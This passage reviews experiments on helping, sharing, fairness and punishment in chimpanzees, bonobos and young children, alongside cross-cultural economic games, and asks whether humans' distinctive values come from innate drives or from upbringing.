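The psychologist Herbert Terrace was more sceptical after working with a chimpanzee called Nim, who moved in with a human family soon after birth and learned about 125 signs. When Terrace studied videos of Nim signing, he found that Nim often repeated what his teachers had just signed, and that his longer strings of signs, such as a sixteen-sign demand for an orange, seldom meant more than short ones.

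The most accomplished of these apes was Kanzi, a bonobo. He learned his first *lexigrams*, symbols that stand for words, by watching researchers try to teach his adoptive mother. He eventually had more than 300 to choose from, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Bonobos Play Pretend?*. In a 1993 study, he carried out about 72% of 660 spoken requests correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl.

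Kanzi could also follow a game of make-believe. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language-trained bonobo*, Bastos and Krupenye (2026) pretended to pour juice between empty containers, and Kanzi correctly identified where the imaginary juice was. To check that he didn't believe the pretend juice was real, they let him choose between real and pretend juice. He picked the real juice almost eight times in ten, according to *A bonobo's imaginary tea party hints that apes can pretend* in Science News Explores. He also did well with imaginary grapes.

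The experiments show only that Kanzi could follow a pretend game that people had started. Two-year-olds routinely invent their own, such as drinking from empty cups, the psychologist Paul Harris told Live Science (*Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*). The experiments also can't show that Kanzi's upbringing gave him this ability. Researchers still hope to try similar tests on apes without his unusual history, according to Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026).

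Upbringing can change what apes learn from people. In 1993, Michael Tomasello, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and Ann Kruger compared three apes raised among people with three raised by their mothers. The apes raised among people copied new actions about as well as two-year-old children, and the others did much worse. Apes who live with people also seem to pay more attention to what people are doing and get better at communicating what they want.

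It is less clear that they come to want different things. In one analysis of Kanzi's communication, about 96% of his messages were requests. He hardly ever told people something just to inform them, whereas one-year-old children often point things out. But not all his requests were for food. When he first met Amalia Bastos, he asked for "chase" and "tickle". She and a colleague pretended to chase and tickle each other, and he seemed delighted to watch.

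Some anecdotes suggest real kindness. Roger Fouts, who worked with Washoe for decades, described how she crossed an electric fence to pull a drowning chimpanzee out of a moat, although the two had only recently met. But chimpanzees who grow up with other chimpanzees sometimes do brave things for one another too, so we can't credit her human family for the rescue.

None of these projects aimed to compare the values of human-raised apes with those of similar apes raised by their mothers, and each followed one animal or a handful. The apes' upbringing was also very different from an ordinary child's. Gua went back to a primate centre after nine months, and Nim had about 60 teachers in less than four years. The researchers trained the apes to ask for things and often rewarded them with food, which may be partly why the apes asked for so much. An ape raised to adulthood by one family, without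 lessons, might have turned out differently.

Even so, these projects count against the idea that surroundings alone explain the difference between apes and humans. Gua and Donald shared a home, but Gua couldn't join in conversation, which matters a great deal for picking up human values. The obstacle could have been her drives, her ability to learn or even her vocal tract. Her failure to become more human also fits Heyes's theory, in which apes lack the attention to people and the sensitivity to social rewards that let children learn from others.

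### Generous and less generous chimpanzee groups

Comparing chimpanzees with other chimpanzees avoids some of these problems. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2021), in *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner*, studied groups living in large forested enclosures close to one another at Chimfunshi, a sanctuary in Zambia. The researchers installed a button about five metres from a fountain. Fruit juice flowed while a chimpanzee held the button down, so the chimpanzee pushing it couldn't drink at the same time.

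Each group had about 27 two-hour sessions, during which the chimpanzees could come and go. One group never took part. In the other three, which had 11, 25 and 44 members, 29 chimpanzees pushed the button at least three times, and most of them pushed more often as the weeks went by. The chimpanzees pushed much less in control sessions, when the juice came out of a fountain outside the enclosure that none of them could reach. This makes it unlikely that they just enjoyed pushing the button or watching the juice.

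One group gave juice significantly more often than either of the other two. To measure tolerance, van Leeuwen and colleagues threw peanuts into each enclosure and counted how many chimpanzees gathered there. In the least tolerant group, the chimpanzees fought more around the fountain and favoured their own families. In the two more tolerant groups, each push benefited more chimpanzees on average.

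Group life seems to affect how generously chimpanzees behave, but the evidence linking generosity to tolerance comes from only three groups. The link also doesn't hold for every measure, since one of the tolerant groups gave juice about as rarely as the intolerant one. It's also unclear why the chimpanzees gave. After about a third of the 3,636 pushes, the pusher went over to the fountain, probably hoping for a drink. The results were much the same without those pushes, but van Leeuwen and colleagues say they can't tell from their design whether the chimpanzees cared about one another.

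Early life and group composition, as well as tradition, could make one group more generous than another. The sanctuary rescued many of these animals from the pet trade and other bad conditions, so their early lives differed. Groups also differ in their mix of males and females. Van Leeuwen, Staes and colleagues (2023), in *Group-specific expressions of co-feeding tolerance in bonobos and chimpanzees*, found that chimpanzee groups with a higher proportion of males were more tolerant around food. *Cofeeding tolerance in chimpanzees depends on group composition*, which followed four communities over time, also links tolerance to who is in the group.

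*Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review of research on children and apes, describes an experiment that provides better evidence for learning. Chimpanzees could choose whether another animal also got a reward, and they chose to give the reward more often after others had done the same for them. Seven-year-old children also showed this pattern, but five-year-olds didn't. A chimpanzee's willingness to give therefore depends partly on its experience. The chimpanzees may only have been returning favours, but people also learn to be generous partly by returning favours.

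So environment can change how generous chimpanzees are without making them behave like people. The groups at Chimfunshi all live among chimpanzees, without language, stories or promises, so comparing the groups can't show how much those would add.

### What people offer one another

Human surroundings vary much more. In the *ultimatum game*, a researcher gives one player some money, and that player offers a share to a second, usually anonymous, player. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, so a selfish first player should offer almost nothing.

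In *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2005), Henrich and colleagues reported on games in fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. People weren't purely selfish in any of them. But average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from about a quarter of the money to nearly 60%, a much wider range than researchers had found among university students. The Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon, made some of the lowest offers and almost never refused an offer. The whale hunters of Lamalera, in Indonesia, offered more than half on average.

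Offers were higher in societies where people bought and sold more and depended more on working with people outside the family. Players often seemed to treat the game like a familiar situation from their own lives. Lamalera's hunters divide each whale by detailed rules. The Orma, herders in Kenya, compared a game about paying into a common pot with their own collections for things like schools. In two groups in New Guinea, people sometimes refused offers of more than half, perhaps because a large gift there puts the receiver in debt to the giver.

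Henrich and colleagues repeated the work with better controls in a 2010 paper, *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*. They tested 2,148 people in fifteen populations and set the stakes at about a day's local wage. They also used the *dictator game*, in which the other player can't refuse, so fear of refusal can't explain generosity. The average gift ranged from about a quarter of the money among Hadza foragers in Tanzania to nearly half in rural Missouri.

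The researchers measured each population's involvement in markets by the share of calories its people bought. People gave more in populations that bought more of their food, and members of a world religion such as Christianity or Islam gave more in some of the games. People in larger communities were more willing to pay to punish unfair players.

Markets may teach people to be fair to strangers, but people who already trust strangers may also find it easier to trade. The Hadza aren't selfish, since they share meat widely in daily life. A low offer in a game may mean only that no local rule covers money from a visiting scientist. The games are better at showing how people apply the rules they know than at measuring how much they care about others. Heyes adds that players may want to please the experimenter, who is always watching.

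### When children begin to differ

If these differences are learned, young children should be more alike than adults. Bailey House and colleagues tested this in *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies* (2013), with 326 children aged 3 to 14 and 120 adults from six societies, including foragers, herders and people in Los Angeles. In one task, a child could choose either one treat each for herself and another child or two treats for herself. In another, she got one treat either way and chose whether the other child got one too.

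When being generous meant giving something up, children in all six societies became less generous as they approached middle childhood, which begins at about six. After that, they began to behave more like the adults around them, and the societies diverged. When they had nothing to give up, children made the generous choice more often as they got older, with little difference between societies.

The early fall in generosity doesn't fit the idea that children start out kind and stay that way, or that kindness grows steadily with the ability to learn. Children may begin to share less because they get better at noticing what they lose by sharing. Local rules then have to get them to share more again, and how much more varies from place to place. This is one way that a better learner, who is also better at being selfish, could still come to share.

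A later study, described in ASU News' *Choose the generous reward* (2019), tested the effect of rules more directly. The participants came from cities in Germany, the United States, Argentina and India, rural communities in Ecuador, Vanuatu and Argentina, and a hunter-gatherer society in Tanzania. Adults and children chose between a generous and a selfish option. Some children first watched a video in which an adult said one of the options was right.

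Bailey House and his colleagues (2020) studied eight societies and found that adults behaved much as other members of their society thought people *should* behave. Children's responsiveness to a new rule developed similarly in all eight during middle childhood, when the societies also began to diverge in how generous their children were. In *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020), a study of 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies, children also began to punish selfishness towards others in middle childhood, at a similar age in every society.

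House and his colleagues conclude that humans have a universal psychology for responding to norms, and that it produces different behaviour where the norms differ. This is close to Henrich's view. But Heyes would point out that a universal developmental timetable could have other causes. Memory and reasoning improve at similar ages everywhere, and adults everywhere may start to expect more of children once they are old enough to be useful.

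Unlike comparisons between societies, experiments can prove that upbringing causes differences in values. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* describes two. Children who took part in a mentoring programme became more prosocial than a control group, and the difference was still there two years later. Children whom researchers randomly assigned to a preschool later had more egalitarian preferences. Extra attention from a kind adult can therefore have a lasting effect on a child's choices without changing her genes.

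### What variation among people can show

In the dictator game, where people choose how much money to give a stranger, the average share given ranges from roughly 26% in the least generous society to 47% in the most generous. Most of that 21-point gap probably comes from surroundings, since genetic differences between human groups are small and children adopt the customs they grow up with. If so, surroundings can nearly double how much people give, even though people in the two societies probably have much the same drives.

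The 26% that both societies give is harder to explain. It could come from an innate concern for others or from upbringing, since adults in every known society teach children to share. Comparing the two societies can't separate these explanations, because neither the concern nor the teaching varies between them. Differences between societies, like heritability, therefore can't explain how people differ from chimpanzees.

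Early behaviour is ambiguous for the same reason, because children everywhere have many chances to learn early on. As Heyes points out, adults reveal what they approve of in casual remarks not meant as lessons. For example, when Western parents look at picture books with their children, they talk about fairness more when explaining why someone should help a member of their own group than when explaining why someone should help an outsider. To show that a three-year-old's sense of fairness is innate, researchers would have to measure what she had already heard and felt, and show that it wasn't enough to explain that sense.

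## Experiments on helping, fairness and punishment in chimpanzees and children

Researchers have given chimpanzees and young children many of the same chances to share food, help someone, divide a reward or punish a thief. A chimpanzee that doesn't act may lack the motive, have one too weak to act on, or be confused by the apparatus. One that does act may have a different motive, such as enjoying pulling a lever.

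The simplest test removes the cost. A chimpanzee gets the same food whichever of two options it picks, and one option also feeds its neighbour. If the neighbour can't return the favour, all that remains of the earlier formula for the value of sharing is m, the reward the chimpanzee gets from another's meal. But other things may attract it to the generous option too, such as the larger amount of food on that side. If b is the strength of these other attractions, then

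pull towards the generous option = m + b

and the experimenter has to separate m from b. Even a good estimate of m wouldn't show that it is innate, because a chimpanzee could have learned to like feeding its friends.

### Feeding a neighbour for free

In *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members*, Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005) tried to find m by subtraction. They tested 18 chimpanzees at research centres in Louisiana and Texas. In some sessions, a familiar group member sat in the neighbouring enclosure and could eat the extra food. In others, the enclosure was empty, so only b could affect the choice.

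The seven chimpanzees in Louisiana took the generous option 58% of the time when they had a neighbour and 56% when they were alone. The eleven in Texas took it 48% of the time in both cases. The position of the generous option affected their choices more than whether a neighbour was there to benefit. But the chimpanzees paid attention to their own food. In extra trials in Texas, where only one option fed them, they picked it more than 90% of the time.

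Silk and colleagues calculate that if having a neighbour had made the chimpanzees 15% more likely to share, the experiment would almost certainly have detected the effect in at least one animal. It could have missed a weaker preference, or one that the chimpanzees didn't know how to act on. Before the test, each chimpanzee learned that it could get food only from the near tray, which gave it a good reason to ignore the far one. Silk and colleagues reply that neighbours sometimes begged, and that every chimpanzee in Louisiana had also been the recipient. Vonk, Brosnan and colleagues (2008), in *Chimpanzees do not take advantage of very low cost opportunities*, again found no generosity in two populations. According to the review *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species*, it also made no difference whether the neighbour reached for the food.

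Frans de Waal blamed the experimental setup, complaining in Scientific American's *On the Origin of Cooperative Species* that the chimpanzees had to understand a complicated device and often sat so far apart that they may not have noticed what they were doing for each other. *Spontaneous prosocial choice by chimpanzees* (Horner, Carter and colleagues, 2011), which he co-wrote, used tokens instead. A chimpanzee picked a token from a bucket and handed it to the experimenter. One colour earned food for the chooser alone, and the other earned food for both animals.

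Horner and her colleagues tested 21 pairs. The chimpanzees chose the sharing colour about 60% of the time, significantly more often than they did without a partner. They didn't favour relatives or high-ranking partners, and they didn't share more often with partners who tried to intimidate them.

Michael Tomasello told The New York Times (2011) that the results were "uninterpretable" because the sessions without a partner came last, when the chimpanzees may just have been tired of choosing the option with two pieces of food. Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016), in *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, add that the food came in wrappers, so the chimpanzees could have learned to like the sound of unwrapping. They also point out that nobody checked whether the chimpanzees understood the task.

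With a partner present, Silk's chimpanzees in Louisiana shared 58% of the time and Horner's about 60%, although the two sides drew different conclusions. The two sides disagree mostly about what chimpanzees do when nobody is there to benefit, which is why the order of the sessions matters so much.

Another experiment suggests that the sight of extra food could produce a small preference like this. In *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees*, chimpanzees were very slightly more likely to pick an option that also fed a partner. They showed no preference when the selfish option also held a second piece of food, which the partner couldn't get. Both sides then had the same amount of food, so the sight of extra food could no longer favor the option that fed the partner, and any motive to feed the partner had too small an effect to detect.

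Chimpanzees may be more generous to close family. *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees* tested mothers with their offspring. The chimpanzees chose food for both over food for themselves alone 79% of the time, but they preferred feeding only themselves to feeding only their relative.

Children don't do much better on such tasks. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, children and adults all did the same task, seated close to their partners. Only the adults were generous in every condition. Five-year-olds showed no preference for giving, and seven-year-olds gave only when their own reward was the better kind. The chimpanzees behaved much like the seven-year-olds. Few people would conclude that five-year-olds are indifferent to others, so failure to give on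 such tasks is weak evidence that chimpanzees are.

### Helping someone who is stuck

Chimpanzees do better when someone visibly needs help. In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported that three young chimpanzees who had grown up with people handed their caregiver things she was reaching for, without a reward. Children of 18 months did the same, and also helped with other kinds of problem, such as opening a cupboard for an adult whose hands were full.

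The caregiver had rewarded these chimpanzees for obedience in other situations, so Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, tested 36 wild-born chimpanzees with a person they hardly knew. They also tested 36 children aged 18 months. A second adult took a stick (a pen for the children) from the first and left it where only the chimpanzee or child could get it. The first adult either reached for the object or just looked at it, and either offered a reward for it or offered nothing.

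Chimpanzees and children both handed over an object more often when an adult was reaching for it, and a reward made no difference. Of those who saw the adult reach, 12 of 18 chimpanzees and 16 of 18 children helped at least once. When Warneken and colleagues retested the helpers without rewards, the chimpanzees climbed 2.5 metres to fetch a stick and the children climbed over obstacles to fetch a pen.

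The children needed less prompting than the chimpanzees. They gave 77% of their help in the first half-minute, before the adult called their name or looked back and forth between them and the object. The chimpanzees gave 47% of theirs that early. The rooms were different and the chimpanzees sometimes wandered off to climb, so this comparison is rough.

Tennie and colleagues suspect that the chimpanzees had learned to hand things over, because keepers sometimes reward them for returning objects. A behaviour that is rewarded only occasionally can continue long after the rewards stop. Warneken and colleagues had anticipated this objection and also tested nine of the chimpanzees on a new task. One chimpanzee was trying to get through a door to reach food, but a chain held the door shut. Only a neighbouring chimpanzee could release the chain, by pulling out a peg, and it would get nothing for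 doing so.

The neighbours released the chain in 67% of the first two trials and 89% of the last two. When the other chimpanzee wanted to go through a different door, the figure fell from 56% to 39%. The helpers didn't beg for the food afterwards, so they probably weren't hoping for a share.

But a chimpanzee that rattles a door also draws attention to the chain on it, so its neighbour may pull the peg from curiosity. To test this, Tennie and colleagues gave six chimpanzees a peg that unlocked a partner's food box when pulled, and seven others a peg that locked it. If b is the attraction of the peg and m is the motive to help, the tendency to pull is b + m in the first group and b − m in the second, so any difference between the groups comes from m.

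| Stage | Peg unlocks the box | Peg locks the box |
|---|---|---|
| First trials, partner at the box | Pulled in 83% of trials | Pulled in 86% |
| Chimpanzee can go to the box itself, before training | 25% | 61% |
| Chimpanzee can go to the box itself, after training | 96% | 0% |
| Partner at the box, after training | Pulled rarely | Pulled rarely, with no significant difference |

The chimpanzees were as likely to hinder as to help, and lost interest in both cases. *Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct* (Melis, Engelmann and Warneken, 2018) questions whether the chimpanzees understood the apparatus. The second row of the table supports this doubt for the early trials, since many chimpanzees pulled the peg even when doing so locked them out of their own food. *Reply to 'Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct'* (Jensen, Tennie and Call, 2018) accepts that the criticism may apply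 to the first experiment, but argues that it does not apply to the second, which followed the training.

That is a good reply, and the design is the best available for separating kindness from curiosity. But only eleven chimpanzees completed the second experiment. By then, they had been through many trials in which pulling the peg for a partner brought them nothing, so boredom could have hidden a weak motive to help.

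Requests may also affect whether chimpanzees help. Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2009), in *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request*, gave each of two neighbouring chimpanzees the tool that the other needed, and found that chimpanzees passed tools across when their partner asked. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* describes another experiment, in which chimpanzees released a reward more often for a partner who was actively asking for it. These chimpanzees had practised leaving irrelevant objects alone, which makes curiosity a less likely explanation.

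A chimpanzee may give in to requests only to stop the pestering, but Steven Byrnes's theory of social drives suggests that the request could also prompt sympathy by drawing its attention to the other individual. If sympathy depends on a brief shift of attention like this, a chimpanzee could have much the same sympathy as a child but feel it less often, because it needs a stronger cue to pay attention. The difference in timing between the children and the chimpanzees would fit this explanation, but it would also fit if children are quicker to work out what an adult wants.

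Experimenters can study what chimpanzees notice separately from what they do about it. *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans* (2025) points out that a chimpanzee may recognise a kind act without being moved to perform one. In its experiment, chimpanzees and people watched short videos of one individual doing something to another, then chose between the two individuals on a touchscreen. This test avoids two of the main problems with the experiments on giving, because the viewer doesn't have to give anything away or operate a device for a partner.

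### Returning favours at a cost

In 2017, Martin Schmelz and colleagues reported that chimpanzees will give up food for a partner who has just helped them. *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* describes the experiment. The partner could take a safe reward or let the other chimpanzee decide, who might then give her nothing. The experimenters staged this, so the partner ran no real risk. The other chimpanzee then chose whether to feed only itself or both of them.

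*Chimpanzees provide benefits to conspecifics after receiving assistance* (2015), a conference summary of the early results, reports that chimpanzees shared about 75% of the time when their partner had made the choice possible, and chose at random when the experimenter had. In another version, they could take four pieces of food for themselves or share so that each animal got three. They shared much less often, but still more after a favour than without one. The finished study confirmed that chimpanzees will give up food to return a favour, and found that they did so more when the partner seemed to have taken a risk.

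Schmelz, Grueneisen and Tomasello (2020), in *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Reciprocal Prosociality in Chimpanzees*, asked whether chimpanzees reward anyone they see being kind or only those who have been kind to them. To show that it understood the task, each chimpanzee had to work the apparatus with all the doors open and collect the food from both ends. It also had to show no preference for the generous option when it was alone and couldn't reach the partner's share. Only six of the twelve chimpanzees passed all the checks.

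In the first experiment, these six made the generous choice in 13.3 of 16 trials on average when the partner had just fed them, and in 11.3 when she had fed a third chimpanzee. A second experiment added trials in which the partner had done nothing:

| What the partner had just done | Generous choices out of 16 (chance would give 8) |
|---|---|
| Fed the chooser | 12.0 |
| Fed a third chimpanzee | 10.7 |
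| Nothing | 9.8 |

The first row differs significantly from the last in statistical tests, but the second does not. Chimpanzees therefore return favours, but there is little sign that they reward kindness to others. They do notice such kindness, since in other experiments they preferred to beg from individuals they had seen giving food to someone else.

The 9.8 also means that chimpanzees who had proved they understood the task gave more often than chance to a partner who had done nothing for them. Schmelz and colleagues suggest that they may have been spontaneously generous to some degree, or that finding a piece of food just before the choice put them in a good mood. A test of six chimpanzees with a single partner can't settle this, but the result makes it less certain that chimpanzees are indifferent to what others get, as Silk's experiments had suggested.

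After a break of ten days or more, a favour no longer affected how the chimpanzees treated the partner. In Byrnes's terms, one piece of banana may have made her more of a friend for a few minutes. Human friendships last longer, but so do those of wild chimpanzees, who exchange grooming and support over years.

### Fair shares

Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello (2007) tested eleven chimpanzees on a version of the ultimatum game, in which the second player can refuse the first player's offer. The first player chose between two preset divisions of ten raisins, such as eight for itself and two for its partner, or five each. First players mostly chose the larger share for themselves, and second players accepted almost any offer that gave them something.

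Darby Proctor and colleagues (2013) reached the opposite conclusion with six chimpanzees and twenty young children. The first player chose between a token for an equal split and one that gave the chooser more. When the partner had to agree before either got a reward, both chimpanzees and children tended to choose the equal split. When the partner had no say, the choosers favoured themselves. But no partner ever refused an offer, so it isn't clear that the partners knew they could refuse.

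Later experiments help explain the disagreement. In *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano, 2021), some second players had another source of food. First players then tended to make fairer offers, and second players used this leverage to reject unequal ones. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024), two chimpanzees competed to have a third accept their offers, which rose over time.

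Chimpanzees can therefore divide food more equally when it benefits them. The far-sighted learner in the sharing example did the same, and this doesn't require a liking for fairness. But people also give in the dictator game, where the giver gains nothing by sharing.

The dislike of getting *less* than someone else seemed much older. In 2003, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal had pairs of capuchin monkeys trade tokens for cucumber slices. A monkey whose neighbour began to get grapes for the same work often refused to trade or rejected the cucumber, as *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* recounts. Researchers then reported similar refusals in other species, including chimpanzees, macaques and dogs.

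A monkey could refuse the cucumber without comparing itself with its neighbour. Suppose cucumber is worth 0.3 to it and a grape is worth 1 (invented numbers). If it expects cucumber and gets it, the prediction error is zero. If seeing grapes raises its expectation to 0.8, the same slice produces an error of −0.5. The monkey would be just as disappointed if the experimenter were putting the grapes in an empty cage.

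Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, combined the results of experiments in which animals could accept or refuse unequal rewards. The combined data don't show that animals object to getting less than others, though they can't prove that no animal minds. *Inequity aversion in dogs* notes that refusing an unfair offer in the ultimatum game makes the outcome more equal, because both players then get nothing. A monkey that throws away its cucumber while its neighbour keeps a grape makes the outcome less equal, so even a monkey that hated inequality would have a reason to eat the cucumber.

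Humans, too, refuse unequal offers partly because they are disappointed. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* describes an ultimatum game in which adults rejected many unequal offers from a computer, although nobody else would have received the larger share, and rejected more from a person. Children also seem to refuse partly out of spite, because they don't want the other child to have more.

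The story of the girl who hated getting a smaller slice of cake than her brother began with a motive that monkeys supposedly share. If Ritov and colleagues are right, the old motive may instead be disappointment at getting less than expected, and the girl may learn to base her expectations on what her brother gets. That would fit the view that humans built new values from old rewards with a better learner. But humans could also have evolved a separate dislike of getting less than others, and the monkeys' refusals would no longer be evidence against that.

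### Punishing someone else's thief

In an experiment by Katrin Riedl and colleagues (2012), a chimpanzee that saw a thief take food could collapse the tray so that the thief couldn't eat. Dominant chimpanzees punished the thief this way when the stolen food was their own, but not when the thief had robbed another chimpanzee, even one related to them.

*Human and nonhuman norms* lists other evidence that chimpanzees care about wrongs done to themselves. For example, captive chimpanzees will go to some trouble to watch someone punish a human who has treated them badly. The paper also mentions reports of *policing*, the impartial interventions in fights that de Waal describes. But a chimpanzee can stop a fight without punishing anyone or caring which fighter was wronged.

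Riedl's chimpanzees probably understood the tray, since they used it to punish those who stole from them. Confusion is therefore a less likely explanation for their failure to punish thefts from others than it is for most failures to share. But the experiment tested only one kind of offence, and a captive chimpanzee may have little reason to make an enemy over a few pieces of another's food. Joseph Henrich's cross-cultural games showed that people also vary in how willing they are to punish.

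Human babies may show the beginnings of such punishment by eight months. *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants* (Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 120 infants in all. Eight-month-olds watched figures on a screen, and whenever they fixed their gaze on a figure, a stone fell and crushed it. The infants came to look more at a figure that had behaved badly towards another.

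If eight-month-olds really meant to punish, this would be good evidence for an innate motive, because nobody teaches them to do it. But it is hard to know what a baby intends by looking. Looking also requires no sacrifice, and the children whom Bailey House and colleagues studied didn't begin to punish selfishness until middle childhood. A baby's reaction to bad behaviour could be the start of the later motive, or the two could have little in common. Testing chimpanzees with the same screen would help, because they could punish without the risk of making an enemy.

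### Brain size against shared childcare

To find out what predicts generosity across species, Judith Burkart and colleagues (2014) gave much the same test to 24 groups from 15 primate species, including human children. An animal could pull a handle to bring food within reach of the others in its group. The puller couldn't get the food itself, because the food rolled or slid back out of reach when the puller let go.

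The amount of help mothers got with their infants best predicted how often members of a species fed one another, while brain size was not a good predictor. Small monkeys such as marmosets and tamarins, whose fathers and older siblings carry and feed the young, gave food far more readily than chimpanzees, and humans fitted this pattern.

This supports Sarah Hrdy's hypothesis about shared childcare. It also counts against the simplest version of the larger-learner view, on which species with bigger brains should be more generous, because some small-brained animals feed their companions while some bigger-brained ones don't.

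The result is less secure than a sample of 15 species suggests. Marmosets and tamarins belong to the same family, so they may have inherited both shared care and generosity from one ancestor. Tennie and colleagues point out that other experimenters haven't consistently found these monkeys generous, and that the order of the tests and the presence of a partner may explain some of the positive results.

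Upbringing could also explain part of the pattern. A young marmoset takes food from several relatives before it gives any, so it has more opportunity than a young chimpanzee to learn that food passes between individuals. Shared childcare might explain why humans like to give, but it does not lead marmosets to care about strangers on another continent. Working out who else could benefit from a gift takes a much larger learner.

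### Differences that survive criticism

The claim that chimpanzees are indifferent to others is too strong. They return favours even at some loss to themselves, they often help someone who asks, and many of those at Chimfunshi gave juice to others. *Altruism in Forest Chimpanzees* (Boesch, Bolé and colleagues, 2010) also reports 18 cases in which wild chimpanzees in the Taï forest adopted orphans, which demands far more of a chimpanzee than any laboratory test. Tennie and colleagues doubt that these adoptions were motivated by concern for the orphans, partly because they tend to come long after the mother has gone.

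Children seem readier than chimpanzees to help before anyone asks. *Does Sympathy Motivate Prosocial Behaviour in Great Apes?* notes that children help at 14 to 18 months even without encouragement or praise. They may have had plenty of both at home, so this doesn't settle whether the readiness is innate. But it appears long before children have the language or foresight to reason about their reputation.

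The difference is larger in giving away food. In *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation* (Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff, 2020), 19-month-olds repeatedly handed tasty food to a stranger, and some did so even when a delayed meal had made them hungrier. Chimpanzees rarely hand over food they want, except to a partner who has just done them a favour. Working together doesn't seem to have the same effect. *How chimpanzees share the spoils with collaborators and bystanders* found that a chimpanzee holding food didn't favour those who had helped to get it. The paper suggests that food goes mostly to whoever is close enough to take some.

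Food may be a hard test for chimpanzees, who have to compete for it from about the age of five, whereas a 19-month-old child has never had to find a meal. Some of the difference between them could therefore disappear if experimenters used something that chimpanzees value but don't compete for.

The most convincing difference between chimpanzees and humans is in how they react to what others do to one another. Chimpanzees remember who fed them and retaliate against those who rob them. But in the experiments so far, they haven't rewarded one chimpanzee for feeding another or punished one for robbing another, even though they understood the apparatus and had used it to retaliate when they were robbed themselves. People do both, even on behalf of strangers.

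Either a new drive or conversation could explain this difference. A chimpanzee can react only to a theft it has seen, and can't tell other chimpanzees about it. A child hears about thefts from parents, friends and storybooks, and sees from people's faces how she is supposed to feel about the thief.

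## Whether children's advantage is general or only social

A child who is upset by a theft in a story has to follow the plot, remember who took what from whom, and care about the theft. A good general learner could do the first two with any story. It therefore matters whether young children do better than apes at everything or only at tasks that involve other people.

If children outperformed apes on every kind of task, that would favour the larger-learner explanation, because more memory and faster learning should help with puzzles as much as with people. A lead only on social tasks would be surprising if humans just had a larger brain of the same kind, and would suggest that children have evolved special mechanisms for dealing with people or have had far more practice at it than apes.

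### Sixteen tasks for apes and toddlers

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same sixteen tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Uganda, the Republic of Congo and Indonesia, and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. The children had been talking for about a year but hadn't started school.

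Ten of the tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward as it changed places, judging which of two amounts was larger, or using a stick to get something that was out of reach. The other six were social, such as copying the solution to a puzzle, using an adult's hints to find a hidden reward, or working out what an adult was trying and failing to do. *Theory of mind* in the table means understanding what others see, want or know.

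| Average score (%) | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees scored about the same on the physical tasks, but children scored about twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, and that children use these skills to acquire the other distinctive abilities of human thinking. They call this the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*.

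The contrast between physical and social tasks is less clear than the averages suggest. The tie on causes and tools depends on a single trial with a stick, which 74% of the chimpanzees and 23% of the children passed. The children did better on the other three tasks in that group. Without the stick trial, they would lead on the physical tasks by about five points. Similarly, about two-thirds of the social gap comes from learning by watching, which had only three trials. Without it, the children's social lead shrinks from 38 points to 20.

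Guessing also hides some of the physical differences. In a task with two options, an animal that knows the answer in a fraction k of the trials and guesses in the rest will on average score

k + (1 − k)/2

so one that knows the answer 40% of the time scores 70%, and one that knows it 60% of the time scores 80%. A real difference of 20 points looks like 10. Lucky guesses were possible in 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones.

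Even so, the children's lead was much larger with people than with objects. Herrmann and her colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that children are better at understanding hidden causes of every kind, including the goals and beliefs behind people's actions. That would also explain why the children were better at using noise to work out which container held a reward.

Apes matched the children on one of the social tasks, pointing out a hidden reward so that an adult would hand it over. This fits the earlier finding that Kanzi, the bonobo who learned symbols, used them almost entirely to make requests. Apes communicate about as well as toddlers when they want something for themselves.

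### Whether the comparison was fair

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, examined nine studies that found children superior to apes, including Herrmann's. They argue that the groups in all nine differed in much more than species. The researchers recruited the children and apes in different ways and tested them in different places with different procedures, and the children had far more relevant experience. In eight of the nine studies, the groups also differed in age. Leavens and his colleagues compare this to early intelligence tests in the United States, where a psychologist took recent immigrants' low scores as a sign of low intelligence rather than of unfamiliarity with English and American customs.

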